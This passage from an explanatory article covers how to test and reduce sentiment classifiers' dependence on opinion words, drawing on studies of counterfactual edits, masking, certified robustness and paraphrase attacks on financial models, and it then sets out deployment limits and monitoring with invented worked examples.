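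Workers swapped adjectives and star ratings, but also made subtler edits. One edit changed a world that "is fantastic" into one that "is supposed to be fantastic". Others added quotation marks to suggest sarcasm. Each edit took about five minutes and cost $0.65, so editing all 1,707 training reviews once would cost about $1,100, not counting the time to check the edits. The researchers read every edit and rejected about 2%.

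The fair comparison is between equal amounts of training text, either 3,400 original reviews or 1,700 originals with their edited partners.

| Classifier and training reviews | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Tweets | Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, originals only | 80.4% | 59.6% | 65.9% | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| LSTM, originals and edits | 81.5% | 92.0% | 82.7% | 68.7% | 86.2% |
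| BERT, originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT, originals and edits | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

BERT's accuracy rose by 3.6 to 5.1 percentage points on other kinds of text and fell by 1.7 points on original film reviews, or about 8 of the 488 reviews. Adding the 1,700 edited reviews to 19,000 originals did not lower BERT's accuracy on original reviews, and it raised accuracy on edited ones from 88.3% to 93.9%.

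This training reduces a classifier's dependence on background words. "Horror" predicts a negative label in the original reviews, but a worker who makes a horror review positive leaves the word in place, so it appears equally often with both labels. But workers do change opinion words. When they made positive reviews negative, the words they removed most often included "great", "good" and "love", and the words they inserted included "bad". Training on the pairs therefore makes a classifier rely more on opinion words. A masking test might show a larger drop afterwards, which in this case would be a sign of success.

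Some of the gain may come from the editors' style. BERT could distinguish edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the edits contain some distinctive wording. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) describes a control that trains on originals and edits from different reviews. If the classifier does just as well without matching pairs, the gain probably comes from the extra variety in wording.

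Programs can now produce the edits too. *CORE* (2022) retrieves sentences from other reviews to use in its edits, and *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) allows looser changes than the workers' minimal ones. This removes most of the writing work, but somebody still has to confirm that each label is right.

### Adding negated sentences

If negation is the only problem, a much smaller set of extra sentences may be enough. In *Lightweight Adaptation of BERT for Negation Sentiment Classification* (2026), Tao and Kamata took short SST-2 sentences that contained exactly one of 22 opinion words and no "not" or "but". A program inserted "not" before the opinion word and reversed the label. They added 1,765 of the negated sentences to the 67,349 in the training set and trained an already fine-tuned BERT for one more pass.

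Accuracy on 400 other negated sentences rose from 76.0% to 99.75%. On the normal SST-2 development set, it fell from 92.89% to 91.74%, or 10 fewer correct sentences out of 872. That drop could be chance, or it could come from the additional training pass itself, since the researchers didn't train a comparison model for equally long without the new sentences.

The 99.75% score is weak evidence about how the model handles negation in general, because the test sentences use the same 22 words and the same insertion rule as the added training sentences. A model could score nearly 100% by learning one pattern, "not" followed by a familiar word. Such a model might fail on "hardly enjoyable" or "I can't say I loved it". It might also reverse its answer at every "not", even though only about half of the negations in *FLUKE* changed the true label.

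The single remaining error shows the problem with automatic labels. The program turned a sentence about people who loved an earlier film into "the people who not loved the 1989 paradiso will prefer this new version" and labelled it negative. BERT classified it as positive, and most readers would probably agree. Tao and Kamata warn against reversing labels mechanically. A better version of this remedy would use several kinds of negation, include sentences whose label stays the same when negation is added, and have people check the labels.

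### Hiding random words in training

The remedy that takes the least work is to hide random words during training, which requires no word list or editor. In *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025) did this by randomly replacing tokens with a mask token at a fixed rate. They tested three fairly small models on posts that mix Spanish and English and are labeled positive, negative or neutral.

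| Share of tokens hidden | Multilingual BERT | Qwen2.5-0.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.510 | 0.492 | 0.520 |
| 10% | 0.527 | 0.540 | 0.532 |
| 30% | 0.518 | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| 50% | 0.533 | 0.457 | 0.431 |

The figures are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Hiding 10% helped all three models, while hiding half helped multilingual BERT and badly hurt the other two. BERT's pre-training already included the mask token, which might explain the difference. The researchers report one score for each setting and don't report variation between training runs, so gains of one or two points are uncertain. A rate of 10% is still worth trying before anything more elaborate because it takes so little effort.

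Adversarial training on word replacements is a related but more targeted method. In *LexicalAT*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2019) trained one program to mislead the classifier by replacing words with related ones from WordNet, and trained the classifier on the results. BERT's accuracy on SST-2 rose from 92.60% to 93.03%, or about 8 more correct sentences out of 1,821, which hardly justifies the added complexity.

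### Voting over masked copies

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, mask words at random both in training and when the classifier runs. Their method makes many copies of a text, hides a different random set of words in each, classifies every copy and takes a majority vote. An attacker who misspells one word affects only the copies in which that word is still visible.

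This makes it possible to calculate how many changed words the vote can withstand. Suppose a text has $n$ words, each copy shows $k$ of them, and the attacker replaces $d$ words. The chance that a copy shows at least one replaced word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Let $p$ be a cautious estimate of the share of copies of the original text that get the right label. Let $\beta$ be the same share among only those copies that show a word the attacker will replace. The vote stays right if

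$$p - \beta\Delta > 0.5.$$

For example, a 20-word review might have 4 words visible in each copy and $p = 0.85$. $\Delta$ is 0.20 for one replaced word and 0.37 for two. Zeng and colleagues found that $\beta$ is close to $p$ on average and use $p$ in its place. With two replaced words, the left side is then 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.37 = 0.54, so the certificate covers two replacements.

That average is too low for opinion words. Copies that show "superb" probably get the right label nearly every time, so for an attack on "superb" the true $\beta$ is close to 1. The left side becomes 0.48, and the certificate covers only one word. Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives a guarantee that holds whichever words the attacker picks, at the stated 95% confidence.

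The reported results also look slightly too high. The paper reports that hiding 70% or 80% of each text certifies at least half of SST-2 sentences against changes to two words. It also reports one certified word when only 20% is hidden, but its own formula rules this out, because $\Delta$ for one word is then about 0.8 and the left side can't exceed about 0.2. The printed procedure raises $d$ until the condition fails, then returns the failing value. If the researchers' code does the same, every certified count is one too high, and the SST-2 result should be one word instead of two.

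A more basic problem for sentiment is that the certificate covers any replacement, whatever its meaning. If a review's only opinion word is "superb", a certificate against every one-word change guarantees that the classifier will still label the review positive after "superb" becomes "awful", which would be wrong. The certificate is reassuring only for reviews that express their opinion several times, where changing one word shouldn't reverse the label. It also doesn't cover inserting "not", because the formula assumes that the number of words stays the same.

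Heavy masking lowers accuracy on short texts. SST-2 accuracy was 92.4% with 30% of the words hidden, 81.4% with 80% hidden and 49.6% with 90% hidden, which is no better than guessing. A news topic classifier still scored 91.1% with 90% hidden. Zeng and colleagues explain that the sentiment of a sentence often depends on a few words, and most masked copies lose all of them when 90% of the words are hidden.

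The practical benefit is resistance to deliberate tampering. RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 was 5.4% under an attack that swaps in synonyms and 17.0% under one that misspells words. The best voting version, which hides words to which a language model assigns low probability, raised these to 23.4% and 41.7%. But it lowered accuracy on normal text by nearly 4 points and required classifying 100 copies of each text. Voting can also make an attack look weaker than it is, because the attacker can no longer use small changes in the copies' scores to choose which word to change next. The researchers therefore recommend averaging the scores when comparing defenses. With averaging and random masking, accuracy under the synonym attack was only 8.9%.

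### Choosing a remedy

Retraining makes sense when another test has found a specific fault, and the fault should determine the remedy. A large drop after masking is not enough reason by itself. If the classifier handles negation, separates aspects and works on the texts it will be used for, training it to depend less on "superb" would remove good evidence.

| Fault | Remedy to try first | Main cost |
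| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses negation | Varied negated sentences with labels that people have checked | Checking the labels |
| Relies on genre, names or other background | Edited reviews with reversed labels | Writing and checking the edits |
| Does poorly on other kinds of text | Random masking at 10%, then MASKER | Up to about twice as much training |
| Changes its label after misspellings or synonyms | Voting over masked copies | Many runs per text and a few points of accuracy |
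| Loses accuracy under masking but has no other fault | None | None |

None of these studies measured how well its remedy fixes errors about aspects. It would be natural to try training on edited sentences that reverse the opinion of one aspect, like those Xing and colleagues wrote for testing. Newer language models may not need this training, so it is worth testing one on the same failures first.

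### Checking whether the dependence has moved

A remedy that weakens "superb" may leave the classifier equally dependent on "wonderful", or on "horror". One way to find out is to divide the opinion lexicon into two random halves before training, apply the remedy only to words in the first half, and run the masking test on each half before and after. These invented figures show two possible results, as excess drops in percentage points:

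| Masked words | Before | After, if dependence fell | After, if dependence moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half, used in the remedy | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Second half, held out | 7 | 5 | 11 |

A tester who masked only the first half would see the same improvement in both cases. If a sentiment classifier only shifts its dependence from some opinion words to others, the shift is mostly harmless, but it means the remedy achieved little.

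A shift to background words is worse, and the tester can't detect it with a lexicon. To look for one, the tester can train a simple word-counting model to predict the classifier's answers on a large set of reviews, once before the remedy and once after. If genre words, actors' names or words like "moonlight" gain weight in the second model, the classifier may now depend more on them. The tester can also check the classifier's accuracy on another product category.

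After a classifier is trained with mask tokens, masking may cause a smaller drop partly because the classifier has already seen those tokens in training. The tester should therefore repeat both measurements with neutral words that were not used as replacements in training. Tests of negation should likewise include negators and opinion words that did not appear in the added sentences.

A classifier trained to depend less on single words should be compared with one trained for just as long, with the same number of words hidden at random. This comparison matters because randomly chosen words produced nearly all of MASKER's largest gain. Both classifiers should also be trained several times, since results can vary widely between runs. When plain BERT was trained on Food and tested on SST-2, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 points over five runs.

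## Using the result to decide on deployment and monitoring

A masking test measures how much accuracy a classifier loses when opinion words are missing. A company deciding whether to use the classifier also needs to know how often those words are missing or unrecognizable in the texts it receives. The invented classifier from earlier loses 18 points of accuracy when every listed word is masked. Suppose each review has one opinion word, customers misspell 3% of those words, and the classifier recognizes none of the misspelled ones. Misspelling then lowers its accuracy by about half a point (0.03 × 18 = 0.54), which most companies could ignore.

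Other changes affect many more texts, and masking predicts some of them better than others.

| What changes | Example | Does a masking test predict the failure? | Better test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspelling | "excelent" | Roughly, as a worst case | Misspell opinion words the way real customers do |
| New slang | "the ending was mid" | No, if the list lacks the word too | Label a recent sample by hand |
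| Polite complaint | "This is my third email about the refund." | Partly | Measure accuracy on real texts without listed words |
| New domain | "strong growth" in news about bonds | No, because the words are present but mean something else | Label a few hundred texts from the new domain |
| Paraphrase | "rose to" becomes "reached" | It can reveal the dependence but not the failure rate | Use paraphrases that people have checked |
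| Writers who avoid listed words | Bad news in bland language | Partly | Compare the measured tone with later events |

### Misspelling, politeness and new subjects

A test that misspells words at random will probably make a classifier look more robust than it is. *Exploring Robustness of Prefix Tuning in Noisy Data* (2022) randomly corrupted financial texts, and notes in its limitations section that damage to an important word may matter more. It cites earlier work in which typos in informative words hurt BERT more than typos elsewhere. A better test misspells the opinion words in one run and matched control words in another.

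Masking often underestimates how well a classifier handles polite complaints. In the invented example, the classifier scored 76% on masked reviews but 90.7% on the 300 reviews that never contained a listed word. People who write without opinion words usually make their point in some other way, whereas masking removes words the author relied on.

Word lists do badly on such texts. *The Dark Side of AI Transformers* (Kumar, 2026) compared classifiers on about 300 customer messages, 82% of which were labelled negative. VADER, a word list for social media, classified 91% of them as neutral and only 1% as negative. BERT classified 85% as negative, close to the true share, although matching shares don't prove that it classified the right messages as negative. RoBERTa classified every message as negative, which would make it 82% accurate but useless for deciding which messages to answer first.

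Kumar's smaller hand-labeled set marks "My flight got delayed, Need an explanation" as neutral, though an airline would presumably want to reply. If the purpose is to find customers who need help, people should label the test messages by whether they need a reply. Some messages now scored as correctly neutral will then count as misses.

Opinion words may all appear in a new domain and still mislead the classifier. Strong economic growth is good news for most companies, but it often pushes interest rates up and bond prices down. *BondBERT* (2025) calls bond news a "domain-inverse" task for this reason. Its model, trained on UK bond-market articles, produced sentiment scores that consistently had a positive correlation with bond returns, and it forecast those returns better than FinBERT and two other financial models. A low excess drop on company news would not have revealed this reversal in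 bond news.

### Paraphrased financial sentences

The best evidence on paraphrase comes from finance. Mavillonio and colleagues note that most news-sentiment indicators in that field still rely on word counts. In *Sentiment Spin* (2023), Leippold used GPT-3 to reword sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of news sentences labeled positive, negative or neutral. The rewording made word-list scoring fail on close to 99% of the negative sentences, while classifiers like BERT still performed well.

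They did much worse a year later against a stronger rewriter. Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, used GPT-4o to paraphrase sentences for FinBERT and for FinGPT, another leading financial model. The study has since appeared in the *Journal of Banking & Finance*. Johnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, reviews the published version and gives the main figures:

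| | FinBERT | FinGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on original sentences | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy on paraphrases | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| Changed labels, Financial PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Changed labels, two other collections | 54% and 50% | Low forties |

The 71.0% is worse than it looks because a program that always answered "neutral" would score 61.4%. That is the share of neutral sentences that *Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis in Document* (2021) reports among those on which all annotators agreed. FinBERT's starting score matches the one *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) reports for these unanimous sentences, rather than the 89.0% it reports for the full collection. FinBERT's lead over the always-neutral program therefore shrank from 35.8 points to 9.6.

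The 71.0% figure is a worst case. GPT-4o wrote 25 paraphrases of each sentence, and the researchers tested up to three that looked most likely to cause an error. An editor who reworded the same sentences without trying to mislead FinBERT would probably cause fewer errors. The starting figure is also inflated, because FinBERT's developers had fine-tuned it on this collection.

The errors that Johnsen describes closely resemble the context errors in film reviews. Both models depended on direction words such as "rose" and "fell", and often failed when a paraphrase gave the same two profit figures without such a word. FinBERT also switched from positive to negative when a company's net loss "fell" instead of "narrowed", although a smaller loss is good news in both cases. It also labeled a neutral forecast negative when sales were expected "to fall between" two amounts.

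A masking test could detect the first of these weaknesses if the tester added direction words to the list. The other two, like negation errors, need a test that leaves the word in place, such as comparing "profit fell" with "the loss fell".

The result of a paraphrase test also depends on how many paraphrases the tester tries. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, applied the same kind of rewording to 185 sentences that FinBERT had labeled correctly. With four paraphrases per sentence, at least one changed the label for about 11% of the sentences. That share rose to about 31% with 25 paraphrases and to 39% with all the paraphrases they had kept, usually around 35. So when a test finds no paraphrase that changes the label, that is only weak evidence that the classifier is robust. A changed label is clear evidence of a weakness,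 provided the paraphrase keeps the sentence's meaning.

They also tested a way to predict which sentences are fragile. Let $\gamma$ be the classifier's lead for the correct label over its nearest rival, and let $s$ be the most that a small rewording can move that lead, per unit of change in meaning as a second model measures it. The score is

$$Z = \frac{\gamma}{s},$$

and a low $Z$ marks a sentence that is easy to flip. It separated sentences that flipped from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.91. The method needs access to the classifier's internals, so it suits companies that run their own model. It is good for ranking sentences, but it underestimates how much rewording a flip takes.

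In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a 93.4% success rate for another rewording method against financial models, including FinBERT. High success rates matter less in practice where outsiders can't alter the text. In *Tripping up sentiment indicators*, Klement points out that hedge funds typically take their text from official news feeds or Twitter, so an attacker would have to break into the feed. Klement worries more about ordinary differences in journalists' wording and about news that language models now write or summarize, both of which can change a score without an attacker.

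### Companies that write for machines

Companies can change the wording of their own reports without breaking into a feed. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied whether companies adjust their wording when they expect programs to process it. The study used the number of automated downloads of a company's filings and share ownership by AI-equipped investors as signs of machine readership.

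They found that companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for programs to process and toned down language that algorithms would score as negative. To support the claim that machine readers caused the change, they used the 2011 publication of the Loughran–McDonald list and the 2018 release of BERT. Companies could see from the list which words a program would count against them.

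The effect was stronger where companies had more to gain from a favorable tone, for example because they needed outside financing. It was also stronger where toning down bad news carried less risk of, for example, a lawsuit. Better business results alone would not easily explain that pattern.

A fall in negative words in these filings may mean better news or more careful writing. Masking gives some idea of how a classifier would perform without the listed words, but a writer who avoids "loss" can also rewrite the sentence around it. A more direct check is to compare the measured tone with something the writer can't edit, such as the next year's results. A second, unpublished list of negative words also helps. If the count of published words falls while the count of unpublished words stays level, writers are likely avoiding the published ones. Publishing the list used in a masking test is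 still good practice, but a list used to monitor people with a reason to evade it should stay private.

### Changing a single word

An attacker can often mislead a review classifier by changing a single word. In *Single Word Change Is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2025) made a BERT classifier mislabel 93.5% of film-review sentences and 82.7% of news stories by changing one word in each. Three older methods could change more than one word, but 49% to 67% of their successful attacks on film reviews changed only one.

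These results come from a deliberate search, so they don't estimate the effect of an ordinary typo or edit. The new sentences had to be fluent and similar to the originals, but a sentence can meet both conditions and still express a different opinion. Some of the flipped predictions may therefore be correct for the new sentences.

Masking poorly predicts whether changed words will fool a classifier, because a replacement word can push it toward the wrong label, while a placeholder mainly removes evidence. Even words that express no opinion can mislead a classifier. Inserting "online" repeatedly made one mistake business news for technology news. Retraining on altered sentences reduced the attack's success rate by 30.4% for one classifier and 21.2% for another. Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on who writes the texts, since sellers may gain from disguising a bad review but few people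 have a reason to trick a classifier used on an internal staff survey.

### Setting a limit before deployment

Before deployment, the company should have people label a recent sample of its own texts and report accuracy separately for texts with and without listed words. With 400 texts in each group, an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about 4 points. If texts without listed words are rare, the company can include extra ones in the sample, as long as it weights each group by its true share when calculating overall accuracy.

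How much harm an error does depends on how the classifier is used. When paraphrases caused errors, FinGPT mostly changed "positive" to "neutral", while FinBERT more often changed it to "negative". Johnsen argues that the second error is far worse for a trader, because it reverses a position instead of just losing a signal. In a complaints queue the distinction may not matter, since a complaint marked "neutral" can go unanswered just like one marked "positive".

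The company can turn these costs into a limit on the excess drop. Let $N$ be the number of texts per week, $q$ the additional share that might lose their opinion words, $C$ the average cost of an error, and $B$ the extra weekly cost that the company will accept. The largest acceptable excess drop is

$$E_{\max} = \frac{B}{N q C}.$$

Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages a week and expects that up to 5% more of them might lose their opinion words. Each error costs $10, and the company will accept $500 a week in extra errors. The error rate on those messages can then rise by at most 500/(10,000 × 0.05 × 10) = 0.10, or 10 points. If 25% of messages might lose their opinion words, the limit falls to 2 points, so the same classifier can be acceptable in one queue and not in another.

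The formula uses the excess drop to leave out the damage done by placeholders, which real messages don't contain. The result is still only a forecast, so accuracy measured on real texts without listed words should replace it as soon as there are enough of those texts.

### Monitoring after deployment

The share of incoming texts that contain no listed opinion words is the easiest thing to monitor, because a program can compute it for every text without labels. With 10,000 messages a week, a share of 20% varies by chance by less than one point, so a rise to 25% is a real change. With 200 messages a week, it can vary by 5 or 6 points, so a monthly figure makes more sense.

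A rise in the share may come from shorter messages, a new product or more messages in another language, so it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. Someone should read a few dozen of the new texts before changing anything. The share also doesn't detect words that stay in use but change meaning, as happens in bond news. *Quantifying Semantic Shift in Financial NLP* (2025) proposes broader measures of change in financial language for stress tests and for deciding when to retrain.

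The company should also send uncertain texts to a person. It can choose the confidence threshold from the labeled sample, but it should check texts with and without listed words separately, because 90% confidence may mean 95% accuracy on the first group and 75% on the second. Some confident answers will also be wrong, so a person should label a small random sample of confidently classified texts every week to keep the accuracy estimate current.

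Finally, the company should repeat the masking test whenever it changes the prompt or the model, including when another company hosts the model and updates it, since any of these changes can alter the answers. Using the same reviews, list of opinion words and control words allows a paired comparison with the earlier result. The company should also test a second set of recent texts, because the original reviews may no longer resemble the incoming messages.

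### An invented example: the complaints queue

The invented company above receives 10,000 messages a week, and each error costs it $10. Its classifier picks out negative messages for the complaints team. Before launch, the excess drop was 8 points, within the company's limit of 10, so the classifier passed.

At launch, 20% of messages contained no listed word. The classifier was right on 95% of messages with listed words and 80% of those without, so it was 92% accurate overall and made 800 errors a week. The company then replaced its feedback form, which had asked customers how they felt, with one that asks what happened. Within a month, the share of messages without listed words rose to 45%.

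| | At launch | New share, same accuracy in each group | New share, accuracy measured again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages without listed words | 2,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Accuracy on them | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| Errors on them | 400 | 900 | 1,170 |
| Errors on the other messages | 400 | 275 | 275 |
| All errors | 800 | 1,175 | 1,445 |
| Overall accuracy | 92.0% | 88.3% | 85.6% |

The company could have calculated the middle column on the day it noticed the new share. A random sample of 400 labeled messages might not have shown the fall from 92% to 88.3%, because its margin of error would have been about 3 points.

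The last column uses a fresh sample of 400 messages without listed words, on which the classifier scored 74%, plus or minus 4 points. People who once would have written "terrible service" were now describing a delivery date and an unanswered call, and the classifier had seen few such messages in training. The change produced 645 extra errors a week, 375 from the new mix of messages and 270 from the lower accuracy on messages without listed words. At $10 each, they cost $6,450, far above the $500 the company had agreed to accept.

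Because the form was permanent, the company sent its staff the 1,500 messages without listed words that the classifier was least certain about. The classifier had mislabeled 900 of these. Staff mislabeled 75 of the 1,500, or 5%, which avoided 825 errors and left 620 a week in the whole queue. At two minutes per message, the work took 50 hours and cost $1,250 at $25 an hour, while the avoided errors would have cost $8,250. The company could also use the staff's labels to train a better classifier, which it would have to put through the same tests.

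In hindsight, the 10-point limit was based on a bad guess about how many messages would lose their opinion words. The 15-point gap between the two groups at launch, which was visible in the labeled sample, was a better warning than the 8-point excess drop.

### Toxicity filters and other classifiers

The matched random control, the excess drop, the monitoring steps, and separate accuracy figures for texts with and without listed words also work for other text classifiers, but a large drop means something different for them.

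For a toxicity filter, the natural words to mask are insults and slurs. An insult is often real evidence of toxicity, just as "superb" is evidence of praise, but people also quote insults to report them. A filter can also depend on the names of religious or ethnic groups if these often appear in abusive training comments. A group's name isn't an insult, so a large drop after masking such names would be good evidence of a shortcut. The tester should therefore mask insults and group names in separate runs.

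Most comments are harmless, so accuracy is less useful here than the share of toxic comments the filter catches, reported alongside the share of harmless comments it wrongly flags. Toxic comments that contain no listed word need their own test set.

The misspelling and paraphrase tests should count for more when deciding whether to deploy a spam or hate-speech filter than when deploying a classifier for customer surveys or product reviews, because deliberate evasion matters more for a filter. MIT CSAIL's *Hey Alexa*, an article about a program that misleads classifiers by changing words, lists spam filtering and hate-speech flagging among the program's possible uses.

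News-topic classifiers usually depend less on a few words, because a football story mentions teams, players and scores throughout. Masking a short list of words may have little effect on them, but the "online" example shows that an added word could still cause errors even if masking produces only a small drop.

Some classifiers have no obvious list of words to mask. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) describes using classifiers to check what chatbots tell people, such as whether a chatbot has started giving financial advice. "You could move your savings into your employer's shares" is advice, but none of its words is a reliable sign of advice by itself, so a masking test has few useful words to mask. A better test would use pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, where only one of the two gives advice.
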